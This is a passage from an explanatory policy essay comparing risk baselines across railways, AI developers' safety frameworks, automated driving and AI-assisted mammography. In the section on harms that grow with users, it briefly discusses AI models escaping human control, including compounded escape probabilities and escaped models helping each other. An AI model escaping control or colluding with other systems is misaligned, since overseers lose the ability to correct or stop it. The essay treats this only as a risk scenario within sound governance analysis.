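In railway regulation, a successful comparison makes the risk acceptable, but under the code it only reduces the amount of checking. The developer must still assess the new model, decide whether its risks are acceptable under the developer's own criteria, and explain to the AI Office why the comparison holds. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Six months is a long time if the model lost its status because somebody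 discovered a serious danger, although the developer's other duties to respond to unacceptable risks still apply.

The provision for older models is a weakness. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's assessment, much as a device from before 1976 can start a chain of American clearances. Railway regulators would ask whether such a reference could still be approved today. Under the code, it is disqualified only if there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, which favours models that nobody has examined closely. The benchmark test limits this weakness, because a new model that is clearly more capable than its reference in the relevant area will fail. Older models are therefore most useful as references for smaller or cheaper releases.

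It is less clear whether the code permits long chains, in which a model that used the exemptions later serves as a reference itself. A newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and the appendix describes the work that exempted models skip as part of that assessment. The natural reading is that an exempted model does not qualify, which would stop chains after one link, but the appendix does not expressly exclude such models.

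### Comparing systems when nobody knows the right answer

All of these comparisons need evidence of how well the old system works, and many organisations have none. Chen and colleagues, at the Australian science agency CSIRO, designed the MARIA framework for this situation. They list four reasons why an organisation may lack the right answers to check the old system's decisions against. Nobody can know whether a defendant held in jail would have reoffended on bail. A supplier's fraud may not be discovered for years. Having three experts spend five hours each on every document would cost too much. And some organisations could measure how accurate their staff are but prefer not to.

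MARIA defines marginal risk as the difference between two systems:

marginal risk = risk of the new system − risk of the baseline

Each risk consists of separate quantities, including safety, security, fairness, privacy and cost. Evaluators can't measure most of these directly, so they use three substitutes. They test *predictability* by repeating or rewording a question and checking whether the answer changes. They measure *capability* with benchmarks and operating data such as speed and agreement with human reviewers. They test *interaction dominance* by having the systems compete in simply scored games, such as trying to change each other's beliefs.

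One system counts as better than another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the evaluators call the systems "incomparable" and specify what further tests or assumptions could decide between them. If they treated ordinary errors and mass failures as separate dimensions, the health-advice agent and the telephone service would be incomparable. That result is more informative than a pass based on total deaths, but it leaves the regulator without a decision.

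Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with an organisation where two reviewers score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria. If their weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point, a third person decides. The organisation wants to replace one reviewer with a language model. It has no record of which past scores were correct, so the evaluators assume that the all-human process is tolerable and look for ways the new process differs from it. The case study covers only the first two of the framework's four phases, preparation and comparison.

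The substitutes have an uncertain connection to harm. An agent can be perfectly predictable and still harmful, for example if it tells every caller with early sepsis to wait until morning. Human reviewers and the AI can agree because they make the same mistake, and Chen and colleagues warn that agreement may not be a valid measure if one system was trained on the other's data. They recommend saving expensive expert checks for critical cases where the human and the AI disagree. This finds some errors efficiently but misses those that both make.

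MARIA and the code also treat ability differently. Under the code, a higher benchmark score counts against a model because the tests measure abilities that could help cause a disaster. MARIA converts its measures so that higher scores mean better performance or stability, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that uncontrolled ability can increase the potential for harm. Both approaches suit their purposes. A model that knows less biology may be less useful to a terrorist but more likely to miss sepsis, so calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means little without specifying the risk.

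### Abilities that no predecessor had

Suppose an update lets the health-advice agent prescribe medicines, which the telephone service never did. The old service's record contains no information about wrong prescriptions. The European Commission's railway regulation deals with such gaps by limiting the comparison to hazards that the reference system covers. For other hazards, the company must use codes of practice or an explicit estimate of the risk. French transport operators must also carry out a detailed risk analysis when no suitable reference exists.

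They can borrow from other fields to do this. STRMTG gives the example of a designer who considers whether a railway standard for fire protection would suit driverless vehicles. The agent's operator could start from the rules for prescribing doctors and pharmacists, then look for hazards those rules don't cover, such as one software fault that causes the same wrong prescription for thousands of patients.

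Samwald and colleagues take a similar approach in the code. A model doesn't qualify as similarly safe for a given risk if it has a new ability that creates a materially different risk scenario or raises the relevant benchmark scores by more than a minor amount. The model then needs the full set of checks, including external evaluation, and the developer judges it against risk tiers defined in advance. The comparison is therefore least useful for the most capable new models, whose new abilities are the main reason for concern.

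It can also miss abilities that the developer discovers only after release. The code requires the developer to update its report when a model's abilities change materially, for example through further training or new tools. An ability that was present but unnoticed from the start would first have to be discovered through monitoring, outside research or an accident.

An operator allowed to compare only totals could avoid analysing the new hazard in detail. The agent averages 65 deaths, 35 fewer than the telephone service, so its prescriptions could kill almost 35 more people every year and the agent would still pass.

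## No worse than what others have already released

When the health-advice agent replaces the telephone service, the telephone service stops causing deaths. An AI company that releases a new model can't switch off its rivals' models, so the new model's risk adds to theirs. The new model's *marginal risk* is the risk it adds to a baseline world, while *absolute risk* is the whole amount, without subtracting the baseline.

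In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the London non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but they are concerned about companies that use a competitor's model as the baseline.

### The case for counting only what a release adds

A developer controls only its own releases. Suppose anyone can already download a model that gives a terrorist group a 1-in-1,000 chance of building a biological weapon, and a second company has developed a model that would help the group exactly as much. If the second company spends a year adding safeguards, the group will use the first model, and its chance will still be 1 in 1,000. The safeguards will have cost money and blocked some legitimate biology questions without making anyone safer.

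Holding back a system can even increase harm if a careful company's users move to a careless one. The rival health-advice agent causes 80 deaths a year among 10 million users, compared with 65 for the new agent, so the new agent passes if the rival is the reference point. If the operator withdrew the new agent to improve it, and all its users switched to the rival, 15 more of them would die each year.

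As with new trams, comparing risks is also easier than estimating the total risk, especially for catastrophes, which are too rare to estimate reliably. According to Williams and colleagues, biosecurity researchers occasionally reason this way too. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add little risk. But those laboratories face much stricter regulation than AI companies do.

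### From open models to company policies

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied the idea of marginal risk to open models, whose parameters anyone can download. In their framework, an analyst specifies a threat, works out what risks and defences exist without open models, and then asks what open models add. They found that research at the time was insufficient to answer that question for misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they asked for better evidence of danger. AI companies have since used marginal risk to decide how much protection their own models need.

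By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, policies for managing the most severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these organisations' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The table gives the first four companies' clauses as they stood then, along with the clause that replaced Anthropic's in 2026.

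| Company and date | When the clause applies | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a highly capable model without "comparable safeguards" | It may lower its own safeguards if this does not "meaningfully increase" overall risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model's abilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security | It may adjust its own security level |
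| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophe could happen without "this particular model" | It need not treat the model as having reached its critical threshold |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards | It might lower its own safeguards, and would press the US government to regulate |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify proceeding | It must publish its comparison with competitors |

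OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. That last condition stops companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but every other company could still end up only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

Meta's test is the easiest to pass. Suppose two companies each plan to release a model that could help terrorists build the same weapon. If each expects the other to go ahead, neither model is essential to the attack, so neither reaches the critical threshold. Yet the attack would be impossible if neither model were released. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

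Google DeepMind narrowed its clause during 2025. In February it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It dropped that line in September but still held that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers use them. Anthropic widened its clause. In 2023 the company would have loosened its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 the clause applied if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

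The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a limited version of the same idea. Commitment 6 requires developers to secure their models against theft, but exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. This is a relatively safe use of marginal risk, because anyone can test a downloadable model and its developer can't recall the copies. The exemption could still fail if a model that is weaker overall is better at one dangerous task. Williams and colleagues consider it less clear whether the code lets developers make the same comparison when they choose safeguards against other harms.

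### Why Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The promise concerned absolute risk, qualified by the clause about competitors. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy in February 2026 that no longer contains this promise. It has revised the new policy several times, and the latest version on its policy page in early December 2026 was *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

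Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem: all developers would benefit if everyone were careful, but a developer that is careful alone loses out. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

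*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary by Williams and Freund, reports a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a capability threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or pause development, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards, which it could relax if competitors fell short, but now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

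### What Anthropic must disclose and who must approve

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, the company must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. It has also committed to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers.

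The policy requires more if the absolute risk across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk. The company must then describe:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits would come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Anthropic estimated absolute risk in the first of these reports, its February *Risk Report* (2026), by asking how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. This is a useful check on the marginal argument, because a company may add little to the risk from a reckless industry even though an industry of companies like it would also be dangerous. Anthropic judged the risks to be low at the time, so its decision to continue did not depend on competitors being worse.

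Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve each report. If marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, must also explicitly approve it. Anthropic does not define a "major role", and it assigns judgement calls about the policy's meaning to the same officer. An officer who wanted to avoid the extra approval could call the comparison with competitors a minor consideration.

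The policy also contains commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a model that can greatly accelerate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor close to developing such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and will delay if necessary. This second commitment is weak because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

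These commitments may soon matter. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Once Anthropic has a model that meets the threshold, or is about to develop one, its duty to delay will depend on what it knows about its competitors.

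Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but they came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and that keeping the promise with its escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They still worry that a report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk will cause less alarm than a pause would have, and that other companies will copy the weaker promises but not the reports.

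Their case for honesty is convincing, but the new policy has no upper limit like HSE's. It sets no level of absolute risk at which Anthropic must stop regardless of what its competitors do.

### What a company would have to verify

Before a company lowers its safeguards because of a competitor, it has to know that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own. Judging how dangerous a model is is hard even for the company that built it. Williams and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model, the company may have to rely on public test results that are incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated.

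The company also has to know that the competitor's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't discover all of them by testing how a model behaves. Two developers may also use different techniques that protect equally well. A company that underestimates its competitor's safeguards will weaken its own by mistake.

Finally, the company must show that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. For deliberate misuse, this depends on three conditions, all of which Williams and colleagues doubt:

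- **Awareness.** Attackers already know about the competitor's dangerous model. They may not, and may instead try a better-known model first.
- **Easy switching.** Attackers can use the competitor's model without much trouble. A downloadable model may require computing equipment and expertise that they lack.
- **No added benefit from using both.** Two models with different strengths may help an attacker more than either would alone.

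If a company had an 80% chance of getting each of its three judgements right, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right about half the time (0.8<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.51). But the errors may not be independent, because commercial pressure gives a company a reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitor's.

Companies can overcome some of these difficulties. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and anyone can test a downloadable one. Verification is therefore hardest when the competitor's model is closed and its developer does not cooperate. But in October 2025, no company had explained in its framework how it would carry out these checks.

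### Harms that grow with the number of users

The terrorist group in the earlier example needs only one model, so a second model of the same kind might not help it. But deaths from accidents add up across agents. Suppose the operator of the new health-advice agent cancels some safety checks to save money, and deaths among its 10 million users rise from 65 to 79 a year. The agent is still safer than the rival, which causes 80 deaths, and the operator could still meet OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain more protective than the competitor's. Yet 14 more people die each year, which raises the total for the two agents from 145 to 159 if the rival also has 10 million users.

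Williams and colleagues make the same point about bad health advice, encouragement of suicide and other harm to users' mental health. If a second company lowers its safeguards, more people are exposed. The marginal argument fails here even if the company has judged its competitor correctly, because the two companies harm different people.

If the agent's users would otherwise have gone to the rival, that would justify keeping the agent on sale at 65 deaths, since every user who switches from the rival faces less risk. It would not justify letting deaths rise to 79 when the operator could keep them at 65. The argument also doesn't apply to users who would otherwise have called a telephone line staffed by alert, well-trained nurses, since such a line would cause only 50 deaths.

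Risks from models that act against their developers' wishes can also add up. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control, and note that a second such model could double the probability. If there were 20 such models and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one escapes would be 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 18%. Each company could still truthfully report that its model was no more dangerous than any other. The chance could be higher if escaped models helped each other, or lower if the same safeguard would stop all of them.

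### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

The result also depends on which world a developer uses as its baseline. Alaga and Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, define a *pre-AI baseline* as a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023-level technology. A *post-AI baseline* includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

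With a post-AI baseline, every release can look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose developers treat a 5% increase in risk as too small to matter, and each new model is 5% riskier than the last. After *n* releases, the risk is 1.05<sup>*n*</sup> times the starting level.

| Release | Increase over the previous model | Risk compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5% | 1.05 times |
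| 5th | 5% | 1.28 times |
| 10th | 5% | 1.63 times |
| 15th | 5% | 2.08 times |
| 20th | 5% | 2.65 times |

For the twentieth model, a developer would report a 5% increase against a post-AI baseline and a 165% increase against a pre-AI baseline. This growth, unlike undetected drift between one company's updates, can happen even when every developer measures the change correctly and no company makes more than a few of the releases. If a series of health-advice agents started from the rival's 80 deaths a year, the fifth new agent would cause 102, more than the telephone service's 100, and the twentieth would cause about 212.

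A strict rule that no model may be riskier than those already available would stop this growth in risk per model, but the companies' clauses were looser. OpenAI ruled out only a "meaningful" increase in overall risk, and Anthropic's 2025 clause relied on the company's own contribution being "small". According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

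Anthropic uses a pre-AI baseline for its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. In a footnote, Anthropic explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold therefore doesn't get harder to reach as other companies release more helpful models. Anthropic could still use a later baseline when deciding whether to release a model that has crossed the threshold.

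A pre-AI baseline can mislead the developer making that decision because it includes the risk from earlier models in the new model's total. If a twenty-first model added no risk to the first twenty, it would still appear to increase risk by 165%. Developers could avoid both problems by reporting a pre-AI figure, which would show how far total risk has risen, and a post-AI figure, which would show how much one more release would change it.

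Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and disclose more about the factors that affect risk. They also want developers to be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. That is difficult for any one company because the combined risk comes from models it does not control.

### Responsibility for what competitors do

Companies can also influence the baseline they measure themselves against. In its February report, Anthropic acknowledged that its work may help other developers build powerful models faster. These developers may train on the outputs of Anthropic's models, which its terms forbid, or study the models to work out its methods. Anthropic's commercial success may also attract investment to the whole industry. Commenting on the August edition in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that competitors push harder when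 they are behind.

A company could therefore release a model, see a competitor copy it with weaker safeguards, and use the copy as the reference point for its next release. If the company counted only the direct risk from its own model, it would leave out its contribution to the risk from the copy. Anthropic argues that faster development could also reduce some risks, for instance by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states, but it considers the overall effect uncertain.

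The simplest moral objection is that a company is responsible for the harm its own product does, even if other companies are more reckless. This objection doesn't require any estimate of total risk. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. They also describe a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some places would hold all five liable. Under Meta's test of whether a catastrophe would occur without "this particular model", all five mines would escape blame.

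Unlike the mines, Anthropic argues that stopping alone could make the world less safe. A mine that protected its workers would not have made the other mines more dangerous. Anthropic's defence depends on competitors carrying on as before when one company holds back. Williams and Freund suggest that competitors might not, because a pause would be a credible signal that the risks are serious and could prompt collective action.

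Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Its chief executive, Amodei, announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also proposed principles for AI legislation. If the pause leads competitors to slow down or governments to regulate, it will reduce total risk by more than the risk of the models Anthropic held back. A calculation that treats competitors' behaviour as fixed would miss that benefit.

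## At least as safe as a person doing the same work

Human performance at a job is a more stable reference point than a competitor's model, whose risk can change with every release. For some jobs, performance records go back decades. The comparison with people is most developed for driving, where regulators have spent about ten years deciding which human driver a self-driving car has to match.

### A positive balance of risks

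In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed fourteen people, including lawyers, philosophers, car executives and a Catholic bishop, to write ethical rules for automated cars. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) concluded that the state should license such cars only if they promise "a diminution in harm compared with human driving". It called this a positive balance of risks, and engineers now call it *positive risk balance*:

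harm from automated driving < harm from human driving

If the balance is positive, accidents the technology cannot avoid are no reason to keep the cars off the road. The commission thought introducing them might even be a moral duty if they could prevent a lot of harm. It also wanted the cars to prevent accidents wherever practically possible, so a manufacturer whose cars are already safer than human drivers would still have to fix avoidable faults. But the rule does not specify which human drivers to compare the cars with.

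### Which human?

In the health-advice example, whether the agent passes depends on which humans it is compared with. It causes an average of 65 deaths a year, fewer than the telephone service as it runs today (100) but more than the same service would cause if staffed only by alert, well-trained nurses (50). With the £10 million nurse check described earlier, the agent would cause 45 deaths a year and pass both comparisons.

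Drivers vary in the same way. The average driver's record includes crashes by people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Counting only sober drivers leaves out the drunk-driving crashes, and a "careful and competent" driver is also skilled and attentive.

Britain's law commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on three safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) says that everyone who replied wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer.

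Britain's Parliament chose the careful driver as its reference point. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make Britain's roads safer with them than without them. The second aim is a positive risk balance for the whole country, while the first sets a higher standard for the vehicles.

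In June 2026 the Department for Transport proposed holding automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent driver, and no higher. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that asking for more than international rules do would delay cars that could save lives. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions, because too few automated vehicles drive in Britain to produce the data, local collision records are unreliable, and crash figures become available only after the vehicles are on the road.

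The department instead drafted ten principles that mostly describe good driving, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and adjusting to the weather. A manufacturer that uses data from human drivers must choose unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers in comparable places. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

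The department assumes that vehicles which drive like careful people will be as safe as careful people. This may be wrong, because a computer can drive well in every test and then fail in a way that no human driver would. The Act partly allows for this by requiring the government to report every year on how the vehicles perform.

### UN and EU rules

A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to the UN News article *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Bennett Jones, identifies two legal instruments, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer has to support that claim with a safety case, extensive testing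 and an audited safety management system. The driving system can't rely on modifying itself as it drives, so the version on the road should be the one the manufacturer tested.

An older UN rule, for cars that keep themselves in lane, defines the careful driver with a mathematical model. The model, which Japan proposed, separates accidents that such a driver could foresee and prevent from those the driver could not (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez et al., 2023, *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*). Engineers can test a system against it, but it covers only one driving task. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining the careful driver as a person who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

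EU law uses a less demanding comparison. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk than that of "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations". The manufacturer of a driverless shuttle can therefore compare it with ordinary buses. The manufacturer also sets its own acceptance criterion, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art.

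The regulation suggests a figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval of Automated Driving* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) describes this figure as an optional example. At an average of 20 miles per hour, it equals one death per 200 million miles. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that human drivers cause about one death per 192 million miles in Britain and one per 74 million in the United States.

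| Rule | Human reference point | How the comparison becomes a test |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | Human driving in general | Left open |
| EU regulation, 2022 | A manually driven vehicle in a comparable service | The manufacturer sets and justifies a criterion |
| British Act, 2024 | Careful and competent drivers | Ten draft principles, then yearly monitoring |
| UN rules, 2026 | A competent and careful driver | The manufacturer's safety case and an audit |

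While the EU rules were in draft, the European Transport Safety Council asked for criteria stricter than current accident rates. The EU wants to halve road deaths between 2021 and 2030, and vehicles that are only as safe as today's drivers would not help it do so.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and compares their crashes with those of human drivers. The figures it announced on 24 September 2026 cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

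| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance. For cyclists the figures were 9 and 65, and for motorcyclists 8 and 43. The reduction was proportionally smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 causing injury against an expected 169. Waymo counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault.

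The benchmark comes from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo makes two main adjustments. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police. Without the second adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

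The human benchmark depends heavily on location. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a company that drove only in Phoenix but compared itself with San Francisco would look more than three times safer than it should.

Waymo still can't adjust the comparison for time of day, and human drivers crash more at night. Its cars are also newer than most, but this seems to explain little of the difference in safety. In an insurance study over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than the newest ones. The figures also combine many versions of the software, so the version now in use could be better or worse than the average.

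The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not directly test the British or UN standard. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver in other research, but can't calculate that driver's crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Still, Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 18% of the human average, so a careful and competent driver would do better only with a rate below about a fifth of the average. The choice of human therefore matters less for Waymo than for the health-advice agent, whose 65 deaths fall between the two human figures.

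But 271 million miles is too short a distance to compare deaths reliably, because human drivers would have caused only three or four at the American average. Before each release, Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether its cars are "safe enough". It does not treat its crash record as proof that they are.

### The case for accepting a small improvement

A regulator might save lives by allowing automated cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers, rather than waiting for much safer ones. Kalra and Groves (2017) made this case in *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND Corporation study. They compared allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of the futures they modelled, the early start saved more lives, partly because automated cars would improve faster once they were on the road.

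The same reasoning applies to the health-advice agent. Suppose its developer needs two more years to reduce the deaths it causes from 65 a year to 50. If the regulator makes everyone wait, the telephone service will go on causing 100 deaths a year, which over two years is 2 × 35 = 70 more deaths than launching now. An early launch could still be a mistake if it slowed the improvement, for instance because the developer lost interest once it had a product to sell. Each extra year at 65 deaths instead of 50 would mean 15 more deaths, so the launch would have to delay the better version by nearly five years to cancel out the benefit.

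This argument depends on knowing that the new system is better. Kalra and Paddock calculated that confirming a difference in deaths as small as 10% would take billions of miles of driving. Koopman and Widen also worry that the argument excuses companies that put people at higher risk now in the hope of saving lives later. They point to a pedestrian killed by a test car in 2018, long before a death would have been expected at human rates.

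Koopman and Widen also show how automated cars could have slightly fewer deaths than average even if the computer drives worse than a person. Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. A person driving the same new car might be safer than the computer. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis which estimated that early users of one automation feature had an 11% higher crash rate with the feature on than off. For these reasons, a 10% margin is a weak basis for approval unless the comparison uses the same cars on the same kinds of road.

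### Negligence in a particular crash

Suppose an automated car runs a red light and kills somebody on a crossing, and the manufacturer shows that its cars have halved the overall death rate. Koopman and Widen argue that this record should not excuse the manufacturer, just as forty years of perfect driving would not lead a court to acquit a drunk driver who runs a red light.

They propose holding the computer to the standard that already applies to people. If a human driver would have been negligent in the same situation, the manufacturer would be responsible. They consider a positive risk balance necessary but not sufficient. To show why it is not sufficient, they imagine cars that reduce pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. They also expect objections if the cars shift risk onto particular groups, even when total harm falls.

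A regulator could accept the average as grounds for licensing the cars and leave individual crashes to the courts. The manufacturer of the car that ran the red light would then keep its licence and compensate the victim's family. Koopman and Widen would go further and not let a company deploy cars designed to ignore traffic rules. A manufacturer that chose not to make its cars stop at stop signs would also fail the ALARP cost test, however good its average was, because making them stop is cheap.

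But judging a system by the crashes it is blamed for can't replace comparing it with the human average. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis that human drivers rear-end twice as often as they rear-end other cars, perhaps because the robotaxis brake for no visible reason. The law blames the driver behind, so a count of crashes that were the robotaxi's fault would miss the problem. Koopman and Widen therefore want companies' robotaxis to do better than human drivers on both at-fault crashes and total crashes.

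Suppose that 20 of the 60 deaths caused by the health-advice agent's ordinary errors came from advice that no competent nurse would give. The agent would still save 35 lives a year compared with the telephone service. But its operator would have a duty to explain those 20 deaths to the families, and would know which errors to fix first.

### No worse than two radiologists

In medicine, researchers can assign patients at random to a human or to a human working with AI, which avoids most of the adjustments that Waymo has to make. A Swedish trial did this with about 106,000 women who attended breast cancer screening. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. For the other half, AI software scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

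Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Earlier results had shown that AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The main test was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Some of these are cancers that the screening missed. They are a better measure of safety than the number of cancers found, because a more sensitive screening method may find tumours that would never have caused harm. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI, 12% fewer than the 1.76 without it, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

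The trial therefore couldn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, but it was designed to test the weaker claim that AI was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a set margin, which the researchers chose to be 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so AI narrowly passed. A 20% increase would have meant about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women.

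"No worse than radiologists" therefore allowed the system to be slightly worse. That is a reasonable trade if AI also finds more cancers at screening and frees radiologists for other work, but it isn't a positive risk balance in the German sense, which requires less harm. The human baseline was also demanding. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the same system would have an easier standard to meet there. The trial compared two ways of organising radiologists, so it does not show that the software could safely work without them.

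### Human baselines for general-purpose models

Developers often claim that a general-purpose model performs better than people on some test, but they rarely base the claim on anything like the Swedish trial. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and found that many were too poorly designed or documented to support a reliable comparison.

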